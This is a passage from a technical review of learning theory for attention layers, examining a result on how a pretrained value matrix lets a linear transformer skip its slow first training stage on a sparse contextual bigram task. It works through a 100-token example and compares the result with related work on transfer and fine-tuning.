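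Boursier and Boyer (2025), in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, prove that softmax attention and its gradients approach a limit as the number of independent input tokens grows. For Gaussian tokens, that limit is a linear function of the last token. They also show that the approximation holds throughout training in a general class of in-context learning problems. However, their attention scores depend on what the tokens are, and the limit arises because the layer averages over a very large number of them. A trained SCB model reads at most Q positions, however long the input, so the result does not apply to the stage when its attention becomes sparse.

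Linear and softmax attention differ more when the model must retrieve a token by its content. In *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025) study a task in which the answer depends on one token whose position varies between examples. In one version, the relevant token is the one that points furthest in a hidden direction. Softmax attention can solve this version perfectly at any input length. As the input gets longer, the error of the best linear attention they find approaches the error of always predicting zero. Linear attention gives the relevant token only modestly more weight than each of the others, so the others together outweigh it. Softmax also had lower error in all their tests with limited training data.

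SCB avoids this difficulty because A stores a separate weight for every position and last token. Duranthon and colleagues also consider tokens that carry no information about the relevant position. Linear and softmax attention then have the same minimum error if all inputs have the same length. If the length varies, softmax does better because its weights sum to one at every length. SCB fixes the length at T, which removes this advantage as well.

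The slow first stage does not always occur either. Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, train a softmax layer to detect a weak signal vector added to a few randomly placed tokens. Two gradient steps on a number of examples proportional to the embedding dimension are enough to partly align the layer's query vector with the signal. They hold the sequence length T fixed as the embedding dimension grows, so their result does not show how the number of examples would depend on T.

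## What a pretrained model carries over to a new task

Training from scratch is slow at first because the value matrix starts out holding only the overall token frequencies. In transfer learning, training on a new task (fine-tuning) starts from the weights of a model already trained on another task (pretraining). Ren and colleagues prove that a pretrained value matrix lets the linear transformer skip Stage 1, even when the old and new tasks have little in common.

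Let P̂ be the transition matrix of the old task and P that of the new one. Theorem 4.1 keeps the four conditions on the new task and adds three more:

- P̂ and P have the same stationary distribution μ.
- ‖P̂‖²_μ and ‖P‖²_μ differ by at most a constant factor.
- The overlap ⟨P̂, P⟩_μ is at least 2‖μ‖².

The overlap is the dot product of each column of P̂ with the same column of P, averaged over the columns with weights μ. A matrix with μ in every column has an overlap of ‖μ‖² with P, so the third condition requires twice the overlap of this uninformative matrix. Under these conditions, poly(N, Q, 1/ε, log T) examples of the new task are enough to recover P and the new attention pattern with high probability.

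Only the value matrix carries over. Fine-tuning starts from

V = θP̂ + (1 − θ)μ1ᵀ,

where μ1ᵀ is the uninformative matrix with μ in every column and θ is a small positive number. Attention goes back to uniform, which discards any attention pattern the old model had learned. The two tasks can therefore have entirely different attention patterns.

### Two shared transitions out of a hundred

Suppose there are 100 equally common tokens, and in each task every token has one fixed successor that no other token shares. Then ‖μ‖² is 0.01, and the overlap is the fraction of tokens with the same successor in both tasks. If only two tokens have the same successor in both, the overlap is 0.02, which just meets the condition. The other 98 transitions in P̂ are wrong for the new task.

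The signal that V inherits is

α_V = θ (⟨P̂, P⟩_μ − ‖μ‖²) / K_P,

which comes to θ × 0.01/0.99, or about 0.01θ. If the tasks agreed on every token, it would be θ. Lemma H.1 shows that the inherited signal is always at least of order θ/(N K_P). With θ = 0.1, the signal in the example is 0.001. The 1/T drift that starts training from scratch is vastly smaller, because condition (d) requires T to be at least 10²³ when N = 100 and Q = 2.

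### The first gradient step

The first update changes only A. Averaged over infinitely many examples, it changes the weight that last token k gives to position t from 1/T to

1/T + α_V (q_k(t) − 1/T).

In the example, the value at a relevant position with a true weight of ½ rises to 0.0005, while the value at an irrelevant position stays near 10⁻²³. The attention signal α_A goes from zero to 0.001, the same as α_V.

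With real batches, the number of examples needed depends on 1/α_V and log T but not on a power of T, for the same reason as in Stage 2. The algorithm then rounds A as it does after Stage 1. According to Lemma H.2, this keeps the relevant positions and leaves α_A very close to α_V, and training continues from Stage 2. (The printed threshold, of order θ/(N K_P), seems to lack a factor of 1/Q, since a relevant weight can be as small as order θ/(Q N K_P).)

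### Why the wrong transitions do little harm

V also carries over the 98 wrong transitions. The difference between V and μ1ᵀ has a useful part, which points towards P, and a mismatch perpendicular to that part. In the example, the mismatch is about a hundred times as long as the useful part.

On average, the mismatch does not affect the first step. It is perpendicular to P, so its contribution to the prediction is uncorrelated with the next token. It makes the output vary more, but under uniform attention every position contributes equally to that variation. The resulting gradient is therefore the same for all T weights, and the projection that keeps the weights summing to one removes this gradient.

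Once attention is no longer uniform, the mismatch pulls it back, since more weight on a few positions also means larger errors from the wrong transitions. While the signals are small, and leaving out noise, the update is

α_A ← α_A + η α_V − η δ_V² α_A,

where δ_V² is the squared length of the mismatch divided by K_P. In the example, δ_V² is about θ². The two signals start out equal, so with θ = 0.1 the pull cancels only 1% of the growth. With θ = 1 it would cancel all of the growth in α_A at first. This is the reason for diluting P̂: halving θ halves the inherited signal but makes the pull four times weaker relative to the growth. Theorem H.3, the formal version of the result, sets θ to order 1/√log(1/ε), so θ does not have to be tiny.

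The mismatch shrinks at a rate proportional to α_A², which is negligible while α_A is 0.001. With η = 0.01, the signals take more than 600 steps to reach 0.5, and V starts to lose its wrong transitions quickly only around then. Training therefore finds the relevant positions with the help of two correct transitions and corrects the other 98 later.

### What the theorem requires of pretraining

The proof does not depend on P̂ having come from training. In the 100-token example, two one-to-one transition matrices drawn at random agree on at least two tokens about 26% of the time. Someone without a pretrained model could draw ten such matrices, fine-tune from each, and keep the result that predicts new examples best. There is about a 95% chance that at least one of the ten would meet the overlap condition, and the total number of examples would still grow only with log T. So in this example,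 escaping Stage 1 requires a value matrix that differs from μ1ᵀ in a slightly helpful direction, which can come from random draws as well as from pretraining.

Pretraining on a closely related task still saves many examples. The batch needed for the first step grows as 1/α_V², so that step needs roughly 10,000 times fewer examples when the pretrained matrix is right about all 100 tokens than when it is right about two. In *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026) prove that better pretrained models also reduce the number of examples a new task requires. Their framework is based on methods such as adapters, which train a small addition to a pretrained model.

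The method can fail if the overlap is too small. With one shared transition in the example, the overlap equals that of μ1ᵀ and the signal is zero. With no shared transitions, the signal is about −0.01θ, so the first step lowers the weights of the relevant positions and the rounding removes them.

Ren and colleagues take P̂ as given and do not count the examples used to learn it. If the model learned P̂ from an earlier SCB task of the same length, it had to go through Stage 1 on that task, so only later tasks benefit. But the model could also learn P̂ from ordinary bigram data, where the relevant token is always the last one and the model doesn't have to search for its position.

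Requiring both tasks to have the same stationary distribution μ is restrictive, because each token must then have the same frequency in both. Word frequencies in real text change with the subject. The theorem does not cover even a small change in μ, although the method might tolerate one.

The formal and informal versions of the theorem differ on whether the sample count depends on T. Theorem H.3 gives poly(N, Q, 1/ε, 1/δ), while Theorem 4.1 and Lemma H.2 also include log T. The logarithm is necessary because identifying Q positions out of T takes about Q log(T/Q) units of information for each last token, and one example provides at most log N, since only its next token depends on the attention pattern. Any method therefore needs more examples as T grows.

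All of the paper's training runs start from scratch, so they don't test how well the transfer method works with realistic batches or how sensitive it is to θ and the threshold.

### Partial overlap and shared structure

Most earlier theory of transfer assumes that the two tasks share some structure exactly. *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) studies two-layer networks that learn polynomials of degree p in d variables. The polynomials depend on only r directions in the input space, where r is much smaller than d. Pretraining on about d²r examples is enough for the first layer to learn these directions. If a new polynomial depends on the same directions, retraining only the last layer takes about r^p examples, however large d is.

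Both results remove the dependence on a large dimension, d for Damian and colleagues and T for Ren and colleagues. But Damian and colleagues freeze the first layer, so the new task can depend only on the shared directions. In SCB, P̂ is only a starting point and training can change every entry of V, so P̂ can be wrong almost everywhere. Ren and colleagues therefore call their assumption much weaker. However, their result does not cover the number of pretraining examples, which Damian and colleagues also count.

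Ren and colleagues also wrote in 2024 that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs was the first work to study transfer learning for transformers. This claim is too broad, because Jelassi, Sander and Li had already proved a transfer result for a one-layer transformer in *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure* (2022). The SCB paper cites that work for its analysis of training.

Jelassi and colleagues train a transformer to classify synthetic images made of D patches in small fixed groups. In each image, one group shows a feature whose sign gives the label, and the other patches contain noise and misleading copies of the feature. Attention depends only on position, as in SCB, and during pretraining it learns which patches belong together. For a new task with the same groups but a different feature, they freeze the attention and retrain the value vector from a random start. This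 takes at most polylog(D) examples (a power of log D), while any method without information about the groups needs at least some fixed power of D.

In SCB terms, they transfer A and relearn V, the reverse of Theorem 4.1. The SCB model should also allow transfer in this direction. If the old and new tasks had the same attention pattern, A would already be correct, and only the least-squares problem of Stage 3 would remain. Theorem 4.1 adds to the earlier result a guarantee for next-token prediction when the tasks overlap only partly.

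*When is Fine-Tuning Scalable?* (2025) also gives a result on shared structure, for general functions of d variables. The resources needed to learn the first task to accuracy ε can grow as 1/ε^d. If the model has encoded the right structure, the resources needed to fine-tune it on a related task grow only as 1/ε.

### Later theory of pretraining and fine-tuning

How much a pretrained model must overlap with the correct solution depends on how training amplifies that overlap. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyze a model that must learn one direction in d dimensions. A random starting direction has an overlap of about 1/√d with the correct one. From there, training on a number of examples proportional to d makes almost no progress on the hard targets they consider, even with correct labels. Pretraining, which they model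 as finding the dominant direction in unlabeled data, can provide a start close enough for training to succeed. If a weaker model supplies the labels, the pretrained model can then outperform it.

For three common types of network, the proof by Yao and colleagues guarantees success if the starting direction is within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the correct one, depending on the network. In simulations, training succeeded from up to about 50 degrees away. P̂ and P in the 100-token example are 89.4 degrees apart. SCB can still learn from such a distant start because its feedback is proportional to the signal, so even a weak signal grows at a steady rate. In their model, the pull towards the correct direction weakens faster than the overlap does.

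*Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) also finds that how closely the tasks must be related depends on the training regime. When pretraining concentrates very strongly on the features of the first task, fine-tuning is sample-efficient only if the new target overlaps substantially with those features. Pretraining on too little data can make transfer harmful. Theorem 4.1 avoids this problem by assuming that P̂ is known exactly. In the 100-token example, the useful excess overlap is only 0.01, so errors in an estimate of P̂ could cancel it.

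*Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves and Boursier, 2026) studies the transfer of a sparsity pattern, which Theorem 4.1 discards. The task is a regression in which only a few inputs matter, and the pretrained weights indicate which inputs mattered before and with which sign. If this information is clean and the signs are right, fine-tuning needs about as many examples as a method with an explicit penalty favoring those inputs. The closest equivalent in SCB would be to keep the old relevant positions as a starting guess.

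Some newer theory covers more realistic networks but restricts how far fine-tuning moves the weights. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that a sufficiently wide network with attention behaves almost linearly around its pretrained weights during fine-tuning. This simplification doesn't apply to SCB fine-tuning, because attention goes from uniform to sparse while V also changes.

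*Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (Shi, Lai and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error of a pretrained transformer that adapts to a new task from examples in its prompt, without further training. The bound has separate terms for the number of pretraining tasks and the length of the prompt. With enough pretraining tasks, the effect of prompt length no longer depends on the dimension of the problem.

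Xu and Chen (2025), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, analyze pretraining and fine-tuning in a transformer with softmax attention and a feed-forward layer. In pretraining, the model learns facts from sentences with a subject, a relation phrase such as "was born in", and an answer. Fine-tuning uses questions that contain only the subject and a marker for the question format. Xu and Chen prove that fine-tuning on some facts can let the model retrieve other stored facts, because the question format comes to activate the features the model learned for the relation phrases in pretraining.

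This requires the fine-tuning facts to cover enough of those phrases. If there are 100 phrases and each fact appeared with five of them chosen at random, 20 fine-tuning facts leave about 36% of the phrases uncovered on average, while 200 leave almost none. With too little coverage, the model can still have facts stored in its weights but be unable to give them as answers. Experiments with two small language models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, supported the predicted trends. Xu and Chen explain how fine-tuning gives access to old knowledge. In SCB, by contrast, fine-tuning replaces P̂ with P and keeps the old transitions only where the two tasks agree.
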